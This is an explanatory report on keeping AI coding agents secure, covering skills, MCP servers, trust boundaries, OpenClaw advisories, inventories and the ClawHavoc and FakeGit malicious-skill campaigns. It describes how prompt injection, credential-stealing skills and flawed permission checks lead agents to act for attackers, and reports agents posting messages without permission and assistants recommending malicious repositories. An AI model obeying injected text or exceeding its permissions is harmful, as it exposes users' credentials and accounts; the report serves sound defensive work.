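# Keeping AI agents secure as their software and third-party skills change

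## What an AI agent is made of and why its security changes over time

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, such as by running commands, browsing the web or sending messages. A chatbot only returns text for a person to act on, while an agent carries out the steps itself, using a real computer and real accounts. Users can extend an agent with add-ons, many of them written by strangers and published in open catalogues. Agents are hard to keep secure because many separate parties write, host and update their parts. An agent that passed a careful security check in March can have a publicly known vulnerability in April even if the team running it has changed nothing.

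### One request, from words to action

In a hypothetical software team, all ten people use the same coding agent on their work laptops. They have added 12 third-party skills (folders of written instructions that teach the agent a task) and 4 MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to other services), one each for the issue tracker, the code host, a test database and the team chat. One developer asks the agent to write the release notes for version 4.2 and post them in the chat.

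Those words go first to the agent software, the program around the model, which is also called the harness or the runtime. It builds the prompt, the whole text that the model receives, and the developer's sentence is only a small part of that. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, also includes the project's standing instructions, a short description of each installed skill, the names of the available tools, and memory, which is notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. Up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes load at the start of each session.

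The model reads this text and can affect things only by writing more text. To take an action, it names a tool, which is a function that the agent software provides, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a page. The software extracts the request from the output, checks it against the permission settings, asks the developer for approval if the settings require it, runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt. Then the model writes again. For the release notes, this loop might repeat a dozen times as the agent reads the list of recent code changes and the matching tickets, then drafts, corrects and posts the notes.

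The tickets and the chat are stored outside the laptop. The agent reaches them through the MCP servers, which offer tools or data to agents using the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for such connections. Each service also requires a credential, such as a password or an access token, to show that the request comes from someone entitled to make it. If the token is valid, the chat service publishes the message, but the token doesn't show whether the developer asked for that message or a line in a ticket led the model to write it.

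The team could have installed several of these parts in one step with a plugin, which bundles them together. According to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*, installing a plugin adds its skills, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) to the machine. A developer who wanted one skill may also get a new server. Anthropic warns that the project's own list of MCP servers does not show every server that a session can load.

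### What is in a skill folder

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the skill format in October, and the company made it an open standard that December. A skill is an ordinary folder whose only required file, SKILL.md, contains a name and a description, followed by instructions in plain language. Microsoft's *Agent Skills*, which covers the same format in that company's tools, gives the example of a skill for expense reports. Its folder also contains a small validation script, a document of policy questions and answers, and a report template.

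An agent loads the folder in stages to save room in the prompt. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* gives sizes for the first two stages in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill. When a request matches a description, the model opens SKILL.md, which adds the file's body, ideally under 5,000 tokens, to the prompt. It opens further files only if the instructions point to them. The team's 12 skills therefore take up about 1,200 tokens until one of them is used.

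The saving also creates a risk, because a bundled script runs without its code entering the prompt, and the model receives only the output. A script can therefore run on the developer's laptop when neither the developer nor the model has read it. The model also picks skills by their descriptions, so a description that leaves something out will mislead it. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat this gap between a skill's documentation and what its code does as a separate class of threat.

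Most skills, though, contain no scripts. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 84,200 skills from the code-hosting site GitHub and found scripts in 14.6% of them. The others work mainly through prose that the model reads and tends to follow.

All this usually runs with the developer's own permissions, because the operating system gives a program the rights of the person who starts it, and every command or script the program starts inherits them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that in agents of this kind each internal stage, from the prompt builder to the skill loader, has the same full rights, so no internal barrier contains a fault in any of them. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools go outside the project folder, but Anthropic says that a shell command the developer approves can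 write anywhere the developer's account can. Claude Code skills have the same network access as any other program on the machine.

Skills can also run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Anthropic uses one for skills that run through its programming interface and gives them no network access.

### Flaws, fixes and suppliers

A vulnerability is a weakness in a program or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not mean to allow. For example, agent software that checks permission for a command only after running it has a vulnerability, even if no one has ever exploited it. The program's maintainers then release a patch, a change that removes the flaw, normally as part of a new version. An advisory is the public notice that describes the flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. Many advisories have a number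 in the international CVE catalogue.

The software supply chain is everything and everyone a program depends on before it reaches its user. For the ten-person team, it includes the people who wrote the 12 skills, the makers of the 4 MCP servers, the code packages that the skills' scripts import, and the marketplaces, which are public catalogues from which people install such software. An attacker who gets control of any one of these may be able to reach the team's laptops without attacking the team directly.

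Prompt injection is specific to language models. An attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a ticket, a web page or a skill, and the agent follows them. The developer's request and the contents of the tickets arrive in the same prompt, and the model can't reliably tell instructions from data, so every known defence is partial.

### Five things that move after a review

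A security review that finds an agent's 12 skills and settings acceptable applies only to those files and settings as they were on the day of the review. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose permissions the organisation evaluates once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's broad access, and can change contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal.

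Five things can change after such a review, most of them without any decision by the team.

An update to the agent software can change how an agent's actions are approved. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer approves edits and commands. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks the ones it judges risky. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic made auto mode the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans. If a team on another plan had not set the mode itself, a statement in its security review that a person approves every command could have become false after the update. Auto mode may well be safer than a tired developer clicking yes, but it is not the arrangement the team reviewed.

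Skills change too. Huang and colleagues traced 750,898 commits, or recorded changes, and found that 83.1% of successive changes to a skill came within a week of each other, while only 6% came more than a month apart. They interpret this as rapid adjustment after release, until the skill settles. The figures probably overstate how often skills in general change, because the researchers kept only skills with more than three commits. Even among those, 58.5% changed fewer than five times after their creation. A change at the source also doesn't always reach the team's laptops. A copied folder stays as it is, while a plugin updates by itself if its marketplace has automatic updates on. Anthropic turns them on by default for most of its official marketplaces and leaves them off for third-party ones.

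A skill's effect can also change while its files stay identical, because some skills fetch material from the internet whenever they run. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill like this on ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent named OpenClaw. It gave advice on brokers, banks and money transfers. Before each answer, it loaded a list of about 60 products from a website, with links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change what every installed copy recommended by editing the list, without releasing an update that anyone could review. OpenClaw deleted the skill after Unit 42 reported it. Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become compromised if the outside material it depends on changes.

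An agent's model can also change. A Claude Code user can switch models mid-session with one command, leaving everything else the same. If one of the team's skills ends with an instruction to tidy up after a release, the current model might delete only a few temporary files, while a new one with the same permissions might also delete old branches of the code. A reviewer would find no new flaw in the skill's text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise evaluating agents under changes of model, tools and access, and add that even identical prompts can lead to different actions.

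Finally, public knowledge of an agent's flaws can grow even when its software stays the same. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published advisories about flaws in OpenClaw's source code. They derived detection rules from the first 229 and gathered the other 217 only after the rules were final, by which time the number of known flaws had almost doubled. An OpenClaw installation left unchanged during that time would have contained, from the start, any of the later flaws that affected its version. Once those flaws were published, both its owner and attackers could learn about them.

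### Whether agents are anything new

A sceptical system administrator could argue that software has always had flaws and needed patches, and that a firm that can update its browsers can also update its agents.

Many of the security weaknesses in AI agents are familiar from other software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to protect them within their existing security frameworks. Zhang and colleagues describe the weaknesses they studied as "ordinary software faults". Access control fails in agents, as in other software, when a permission check comes too late or covers too little. Injection, in which a program treats outside data as a command, has affected databases for decades, and prompt injection is a related attack. Attackers have long used unsafe updates to deliver malware through legitimate programs.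 The purchasing agent in the agencies' example is also a case of a long-known problem called the confused deputy, in which a program has more authority than the person steering it.

The same agencies nonetheless judge agents harder to secure than traditional systems. One reason is that agents can take instructions in natural language. In a conventional package, a reviewer or a scanner (a tool that inspects a package or skill for signs of danger) can at least look for code that opens files or contacts servers. In a skill without scripts, the harmful part may be an ordinary English sentence, and its effect depends on the model and the rest of the prompt.

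An agent also inherits broad authority. It already has access to the shell, stored credentials and logged-in sessions, and it is built to act on what it reads, so a missing check can let untrusted text lead directly to an action on the computer. Unit 42 instead distinguished malicious skills from malware on npm and PyPI, the main catalogues of JavaScript and Python packages, by arguing that language runtimes and containers often restrain such malware. That argument is weaker because many npm packages also run with the developer's full permissions.

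An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how much the setting matters. They ran two code-analysis tools over the 217 later OpenClaw flaws. The flaws were of ordinary kinds, but with their standard rules the tools caught only 21.7% and 13.8% of them. With rules for agent software, they caught 66.8% and 75.1%. These figures come from a single project, and on live code the new rules produced so many doubtful findings that people had to sort through them by hand.

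The marketplaces are younger than package registries, though this difference may fade soonest. npm and PyPI are both more than fifteen years old, while the skill format is little more than a year old. In *Agent Skills*, the programmer Willison (2025) found its specification "quite heavily under-specified". ClawHub added outside screening of published skills only after researchers exposed several malicious campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

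For these reasons, a normal patching routine will only partly protect the ten-person team. It suits the agent software, which has a maintainer and numbered versions. It works less well for skills, because the format requires a name and a description but no version number, and a newer skill is not reliably safer. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on 876 skill changes meant to improve security, and the number of serious findings fell in only 15.2% of cases with one scanner and 10.8% with the other. Scanners miss some problems, so they may also have missed some real improvements. The team cannot patch a web page that a skill reads every morning, and to manage that risk it would first have to know that the skill reads the page.

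## Listing what the agent can reach and where an attack can enter

An inventory is a written list of an agent's parts, its access and the outside text it takes in, such as the web page that one of the team's skills reads every morning. When an advisory appears, the team can check the list to see whether any of the ten laptops runs the affected version. After a theft, the team can see which passwords to replace. The list also gives a first picture of the agent's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can influence or enter the system.

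### Making the inventory

An inventory with eight entries is enough for a small team. Somebody installed or chose the agent software, the model, the skills and the MCP servers, so the team can look these up on each laptop. It should do this from inside a running session, because the project's own list of servers can be incomplete. The other four entries are credentials, the data the agent can read, the actions it can take and outside content. These take more thought because no single screen shows them.

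The team should list everything the agent's permissions allow, even what its instructions forbid. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that the cloud provider AWS and the security training organisation SANS consider instructions in a prompt to be only suggestions. They recommend default-deny, under which an agent can do only what someone has expressly allowed. If a developer's laptop holds a password for the live customer database, that database goes on the list, even if the agent's instructions tell it never to connect.

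The ten-person team's inventory might look like this:

| Entry | What the team records | Who else can change it or write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | One coding agent; 8 laptops on the current version, 2 on the one before | The software's maintainer |
| Model | The default model; any developer can switch during a session | The model's supplier |
| Skills | 12, each with its source and copying date; 2 contain scripts, 1 reads a web page when it runs | The skills' authors; the owner of the web page |
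| MCP servers | 4: issue tracker, code host, test database, team chat | The servers' makers |
| Credentials | One token for each server; also the keys and logins stored on each laptop | Administrators of the four services |
| Readable data | Source code, tickets, chat history, test data, and any file the developer can open | Anyone who can add to these |
| Possible actions | Run commands, edit files, change code and tickets, post messages, alter test data | Whoever sets permissions on the laptop or at the service |
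| Outside content | Customers' tickets, code from outside contributors, web pages, guests' chat messages | Customers, contributors, site owners, guests |

The right-hand column takes the longest to fill in and is the most useful for security. For example, customers can write tickets, which are easy to mistake for internal data.

To judge quickly how urgent the rest of the work is, the team can check whether its agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, describes this combination, which is sometimes called the lethal trifecta. When an agent has all three, an instruction hidden in a web page or ticket can make it send private data out. The team's agent does have all three, since it reads unreleased code and customers' tickets and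 can run commands with network access. The check has to cover the whole agent because the three abilities may come from different add-ons that each seem harmless alone, such as a server that only reads tickets and another that only posts messages.

### Five places where the software should check

The inventory lists what an outsider can write and what the agent can do. Checks between the two belong at trust boundaries, the points where data from a less trusted source enters a part of the system that can do more. Zhang and colleagues located these boundaries in OpenClaw using STRIDE, a method that sorts threats into six kinds, such as spoofing and tampering. They diagrammed how data moves through the agent and asked, at each crossing, what an attacker could control, what powerful operation came next, and which component stood in between. They found five boundaries, each with a yes-or-no question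 to ask about the agent software. The team's request for release notes crosses all five.

Some text that the software adds to the prompt is not safe to place among trusted instructions. A customer's ticket is one example, so the software should at least mark it as outside material. The same concern applies when the agent saves a note to memory, because a sentence from a ticket it read in October could then enter a prompt in November. Text can also come from other agents. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw stored messages from one agent session to another as if the user had typed them, so anyone who could influence one session could instruct other sessions. The fix attached a record of origin to each message.

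An attack can also enter through data that the agent puts into a command. To list the changes since the last release, for example, the agent may include the name of a code branch, which somebody outside the team may have chosen. The software has to decide whether that name is safe to pass to the program that will run the command. OpenClaw checked the text of each command against its rules for approved commands, but the shell, the program that runs typed commands, did not always interpret the text the same way, so commands that the rules should have stopped could run. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the software work out what the shell will actually do, or run approved commands without the shell.

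The third boundary checks whether an action stays inside its sandbox, its folder and its size limit, since even a well-formed action can reach too far. The release notes need one new file in the project folder. Checking the file's apparent location is not enough, because a link inside that folder can lead somewhere else on the disk. In a related fault, OpenClaw passed on requests to share folders with its sandbox without checking them, which could expose sensitive parts of the computer. Its developers added a check that refuses a list of such folders. On the team's laptops, approved shell commands run with the developer's full rights, so without a sandbox they often fail to stay within these limits.

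Outgoing traffic includes web requests, log entries and error messages as well as the message the developer asked for. Any of these can carry private data, so the software should check whether each is safe to send or record. The finished notes might mention a security fix from a private ticket, while a failed post might write the chat token into a log. OpenClaw has a gateway, a central program that passes messages between its parts. A setting for the gateway's address accepted any address, so the agent could connect to an attacker's server and send its access token there. After the fix, the affected code uses only the address in the configuration.

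A request reaches the fifth boundary first. Before the agent software acts on the request, it should check that the caller is allowed to make it. This check is simple if only the developer at the keyboard can start the team's agent, but if the team lets people start it from the chat, the software must identify each sender. OpenClaw's connection to the chat service Nextcloud Talk accepted a sender whose display name matched an approved user's, even though users can change their display names at will. The fix was to match only the permanent identifier that Nextcloud assigns to each account. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories with this cause, across several chat services.

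Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, had a similar weakness. The security company Manifold Security found that the extension waited for a user's click before running one of nine built-in tasks but did not check that the click was real (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Other installed extensions could therefore make it read the user's email, documents and calendar.

Zhang and colleagues left two of STRIDE's six threats out of their categories, system overload and the loss of a reliable record of who did what. Their method examines source code, where overload is hard to see, and they treated record-keeping as a separate concern. A team that asks only the five questions would therefore not check whether it could reconstruct an agent's actions afterwards, or whether anything would stop an agent that keeps repeating a failing step.

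### Where reported weaknesses cluster

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by the part of the system that contained the flaw. The right-hand column below adds the nearest counterpart in the example team's setup.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Counterpart on the team's laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 (25.7%) | None, unless the agent accepts connections from other machines |
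| Messaging channels | 119 (25.3%) | Team chat, if people can start the agent from it |
| Command rules | 77 (16.4%) | Permission settings for shell commands |
| Tool dispatch | 69 (14.7%) | Built-in tools and the 4 MCP servers |
| Sandbox | 39 (8.3%) | The sandbox, if the team uses one |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 28 (6.0%) | The 12 skills |
| Text given to the model | 11 (2.3%) | Everything in the prompt |
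| Other | 6 (1.3%) | The operating system, the model supplier's service, other agents |

Just over half of the advisories concern the gateway and the messaging channels, which let people reach OpenClaw from a phone. A coding agent that a developer starts in a terminal may have neither. Of the other 230 advisories, 146 concern command rules and tool dispatch, so those are probably better places for this team to look first.

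The low figure for text given to the model does not mean that the risk of prompt injection is low. An advisory normally describes a correctable fault in the code, such as copying a chat channel's title into trusted instructions. When a model obeys an attacker's instructions in a ticket, there is no faulty line to correct, so the same danger can exist without an advisory. The count for skills is also incomplete because it covers flaws in how OpenClaw installs and loads skills but leaves out most of what the skills contain.

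Advisory counts also depend on where researchers look. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, command rules were the largest category, at 24.2%. By April they ranked third, although the number of advisories about them had risen from 46 to 77. The counts don't show how flaws combine, either. Suwansathit and colleagues traced three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together would have let an attacker without a password run code on the computer.

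People who run agents also report problems that never become advisories. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 security-labelled issues in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. They matched each report to CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and found 521 instances of 59 types.

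Access problems, such as weak logins and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3% of the instances. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4%, injection 16.7%, unsafe execution (including untrusted skills) 11.7%, poorly protected credentials 6.7%, and network weaknesses 4.2%. Runaway resource use and poor monitoring made up 3.5% each. In one post, an agent stuck in a loop had used about two million tokens in six hours while its owner slept.

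These percentages describe complaints, and Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit the weaknesses. They warn against reading the figures as a measure of how common each problem is. Companies that use agents privately may never post about them. Reddit also counts for more than GitHub, with 329 of the 521 instances, because a Reddit post produced about two instances on average and a GitHub issue about one. The study is more useful for showing setup mistakes, such as leaving an agent open to the internet, which no advisory about the code would record.

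Zhang and colleagues classified their 446 advisories by type of weakness and also found that access problems were the most common. Authorisation bypass accounted for 77 advisories, followed by path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) with 31 and command injection with 30. The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than three independent studies would give, because all three examine OpenClaw and the two advisory studies draw on the same public list over overlapping dates.

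OpenClaw is also an unusual project. Li and colleagues describe it as a weekend experiment from November 2025 that became the most-starred software project on GitHub by 3 March 2026. In its early months, it had no security response team and did not require code review for skills submitted to its marketplace. Such a project attracts many researchers and gives them many flaws to find. An older agent from a company with a security department could have a different mix of flaws, or a similar mix that fewer outsiders have looked for.

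The five questions probably apply to more agents than the percentages do. Any agent that acts on a computer has to build prompts, run tools, contact services and decide whose requests to accept. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect their categories to fit other agents, though they have not tested any.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Access flaws can be hard to find, but a maintainer can usually fix them once they are known. Prompt injection is harder to fix, and comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, shows why. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database query into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database can't treat the text as part of the command.

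Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to prioritize instructions or by putting markers around outside material, but the model still interprets the markers in the same way as everything else. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls models "inherently confusable" deputies because, unlike classic confused deputies, they can't be repaired.

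OpenAI takes a similar view. Fortune (2025) quotes a December 2025 company post saying that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) added in March that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases is of little use against a ticket that reads like an ordinary request from a colleague. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP still considered prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

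Recent models resist it much better. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which is no longer the company's newest model. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A sceptic could fairly ask whether a problem this rare still deserves special treatment.

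Even when no test attack succeeds, the remaining risk matters for an agent with the access in the team's inventory. If the 129 scenarios had been a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers do not choose at random and can keep trying. VentureBeat reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models would probably do better, but the difference between the two settings is a reason not to assume that a good score for one kind of agent applies to another.

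David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. One entry in the team's table breaks this rule, because the agent holds the token for the code host while it reads customers' tickets, and no customer would be given that token.

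The other checks would still be necessary with better models. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit faults in the agent software even when the model refuses every dangerous request, such as when the software writes untrusted text to a log or a secret to an error message. The inventory therefore needs separate lines for the model and the software.

### The OWASP and MITRE lists as checklists

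Two public lists can help a team find what its inventory has missed. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranking of web application risks, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. David C notes that OWASP's separate list for language-model applications in general ranks prompt injection first. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains CWE, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems.

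Akhond and colleagues cite both lists for risks that CWE does not always capture well: prompt injection through outside content, misuse of tools, poisoning of memory and abuse of an agent's workflow. The team can check each of these against its table. Misuse of tools corresponds to the row on possible actions, but poisoning of memory has no matching entry because the table omits the agent's saved notes. They should go under readable data, with a comment that anything the agent reads may end up in them.

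The OWASP list has only ten headings, so the whole team can finish a review based on it in one meeting. ATLAS is longer and follows the attacker's progress, so it is better for working through one scenario in detail. Suwansathit and colleagues built a shorter sequence of this kind for OpenClaw. Five of its six stages come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. They are initial access, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. The researchers added the sixth, context manipulation, after initial access. In this stage, the attacker changes what the model treats as true or required. The team can follow a customer's ticket through these stages to see which tools and tokens would matter at each one.

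Neither list can replace the inventory, since a general catalogue of threats can't show which laptop holds which token.

### How an inventory goes wrong

A team usually lists only the agents it remembers. Suppose one of the ten developers tried OpenClaw in February on an old laptop, connected it to the team chat and returned to the coding agent in March. The laptop is still running without updates and its chat token still works, but the inventory covers only the coding agent. Browser assistants are also easy to leave out because people tend to think of them as part of the browser.

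An inventory can list an agent but misstate what it can reach. One Reddit user in the York sample had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, then reported that it was sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. A browser already logged in to Instagram would explain how the agent reached that site, though nobody confirmed the cause. If an agent can control a browser, the inventory has to include every site where that browser is logged in.

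Copied skills cause a different error. A developer might copy the release-notes skill's folder, change a few lines and send the result to two colleagues. The inventory still shows one skill under that name, but the laptops now hold two versions of it. If the original author fixes a dangerous instruction, the copies keep the old text. Recording a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's exact contents) for every file in the folder would reveal the difference.

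Credentials often keep working after they are no longer needed. When the team removes an MCP server from a laptop, for example, the service normally keeps accepting the server's token until someone cancels it. If the token is still in a file on the laptop, any agent running under that developer's account can read it. Another Reddit user complained that OpenClaw kept "logins, bank tokens, and keys in basic text files".

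Permissions for people can become outdated too. OpenClaw's Telegram connection once allowed owners to approve contacts by username. If an approved contact gave up their username, the next person to claim it would have gained that contact's access to the agent. OpenClaw fixed this by requiring Telegram's permanent account numbers, and its repair tool converts old entries.

The team can catch many of these errors by making the list twice, once from the laptops and once from the services. The administration pages of a code host or chat service typically show which tokens exist, and often when each was last used. A token that doesn't match any agent on the list is either left over from something the team removed or in use by an agent nobody wrote down. If nobody recognises it, the team can cancel it and see what stops working.

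## How common harmful skills are

The team's inventory records where each of its 12 skills came from, but not whether the author meant harm. A malicious skill is one that somebody wrote or altered to do harm. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone else could exploit, whatever its author intended. Published estimates of how many skills are harmful range from under 1% to over a third, largely because some studies count malicious and vulnerable skills together. The lower figures are better evidence of how many skills are malicious.

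### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first large case began in late January 2026 on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, where anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill. According to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, a Chinese antivirus company's emergency response team, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. Four days later, seven publishers uploaded 386 more.

The security company Koi exposed and named the campaign on 1 February. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. They judged 341 malicious, and Yomtov checked every finding. Koi attributes 335 of these to what looks like a single campaign because they used nearly identical tactics.

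The malicious skills claimed to do things people commonly search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 34 trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket and 17 connections to Google Workspace. Another 28 posed as automatic updaters, and 29 had names a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line tool. The documentation looked professional, but it listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware.

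On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, documents, Telegram chats, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. The Windows malware could record keystrokes. One of the six unrelated skills was disguised as a weather tool and sent out the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for paid AI services.

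Four days after Koi's report, Antiy CERT published a count of 1,184 malicious skills. Koi had counted only those on the marketplace during its audit, while Antiy CERT counted every malicious package that had ever appeared there, including those ClawHub had already removed. The higher count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the number of malicious skills had tripled. On 16 February, Koi raised its figure to 824, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. By Koi's figures alone, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, while their share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%.

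Antiy CERT traced its 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which had published 1,067 of them. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Because marketplaces did not verify publishers' identities, ClawHub could not distinguish the 12 accounts from honest newcomers in advance. It removed most of the skills and began to hide any skill that three different users report. Antiy CERT considers these steps necessary but far from sufficient.

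### The FakeGit campaign

A second campaign spread mainly through GitHub. *AgentBaiting* (July 2026), by Island, which sells a web browser for businesses, describes FakeGit, an operation that had targeted developers with fake software projects for years. Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. Most of the AI-themed repositories were recent, and the wave peaked in April.

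The attackers copied real projects and imitated their owners, in one case with a username that differed by a single character. Running the download installed SmartLoader, which then installed StealC, a program that steals passwords and active browser sessions. The attackers advertised about 62% of the fake skills and servers for business or developer uses, such as connecting to Jenkins and Docker, two common tools for building and running software. A ten-person software team looking for a fifth MCP server could easily have come across a fake one.

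Public catalogues made the repositories easier to find and trust. Island counted more than 600 listings, and some repeated the attackers' installation instructions. Island could not tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the catalogues had collected them automatically.

AI assistants also found the repositories without anyone giving them a link. When Island's researchers asked for a free server for the retailer Walmart, both Gemini and ChatGPT recommended a malicious one first. When they asked for a skill for writing film prompts, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but repeated the installation instructions of a malicious alternative. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious contents and rejected them. Island gives no failure rate for these tests, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

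### How the measurements compare

Counts from two campaigns can't show how common malicious skills are overall, so several groups have scanned large collections. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, searched two catalogues for 14 suspicious patterns. Some of the same researchers then tested what suspicious skills do in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They used a pattern search to pick 4,287 skills out of 98,380, ran each one in a sandbox stocked with fake credentials, and recorded what it read, changed and contacted. Of the skills they ran, 762 showed at least one warning sign, and the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious.

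The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills with fixed rules and language models. Its researchers then checked some of the flagged skills by hand (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*). The antivirus company ESET (2026) ran the largest scan, of about 900,000 skills. *ClawdPwned*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives another count for ClawHub.

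*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, University of Luxembourg, 2026) describes a method that uses a small language model to find the passages most likely to steer an agent and a stronger model to judge them. People then reviewed 359 of the skills the method flagged.

In the table, "vendor" marks a company that sells security products.

| Study | Sample | Date | Method | What it counted | Result |
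|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first study | 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | December 2025 | Code rules and language-model classifiers | Malice, careless code and risky patterns together | 26.1%; 5.2% with a high-severity pattern |
| Liu and colleagues, second study | 98,380 skills from the same two catalogues | January 2026 | Pattern search, sandbox test, human review | Malicious behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |
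| Koi (vendor) | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | About 1 February 2026 | Audit with an AI agent; a researcher checked each finding | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk (vendor) | 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub's history | Early February 2026 | Rules and language models; partial human review | Any issue; critical issues; confirmed malice | 1,467 (36.82%); 534 (13.4%); 76 (1.9%) |
| Antiy CERT (vendor) | ClawHub's full history | To 5 February 2026 | Malware analysis | Malicious packages, including removed ones | 1,184; no total given |
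| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 ClawHub skills | 2026 | Review against an OWASP list of risks | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
| ESET (vendor) | About 900,000 skills from popular repositories | March to May 2026 | Automated scan and further analysis | Suspicious skills; malicious skills | 25,000 (2.8%); over 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | About 134,000 skills from LobeHub, skills.sh and ClawHub | By June 2026 | Two language models, then human review | Malicious skills, without offensive security tools | 131 (0.1%) |

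Vendors have a reason to make the danger look large. Koi's report ends by promoting its own protection, and Snyk's recommends several Snyk products. But commercial interest doesn't explain the spread of results, since a mostly academic team produced the 26.1% figure and ESET, a vendor, reports one of the lowest shares of malicious skills. Koi also published the names of all 341 skills, so others could check them. Vendors and academics aren't fully separate groups either, since Yi Liu, the first-named author of both Liu studies, works at Quantstamp, a company that audits blockchain software.

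### What each study counted as harmful

The largest differences between estimates come from definitions. In their first study, Liu and colleagues used "vulnerability" for deliberate theft, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because their method could not reliably tell these apart. A skill could count just because its script did not specify exact versions of the packages it used. The method flagged a "vulnerability" in 67.4% of skills for security testing, though much of what it detected was the tools' normal work.

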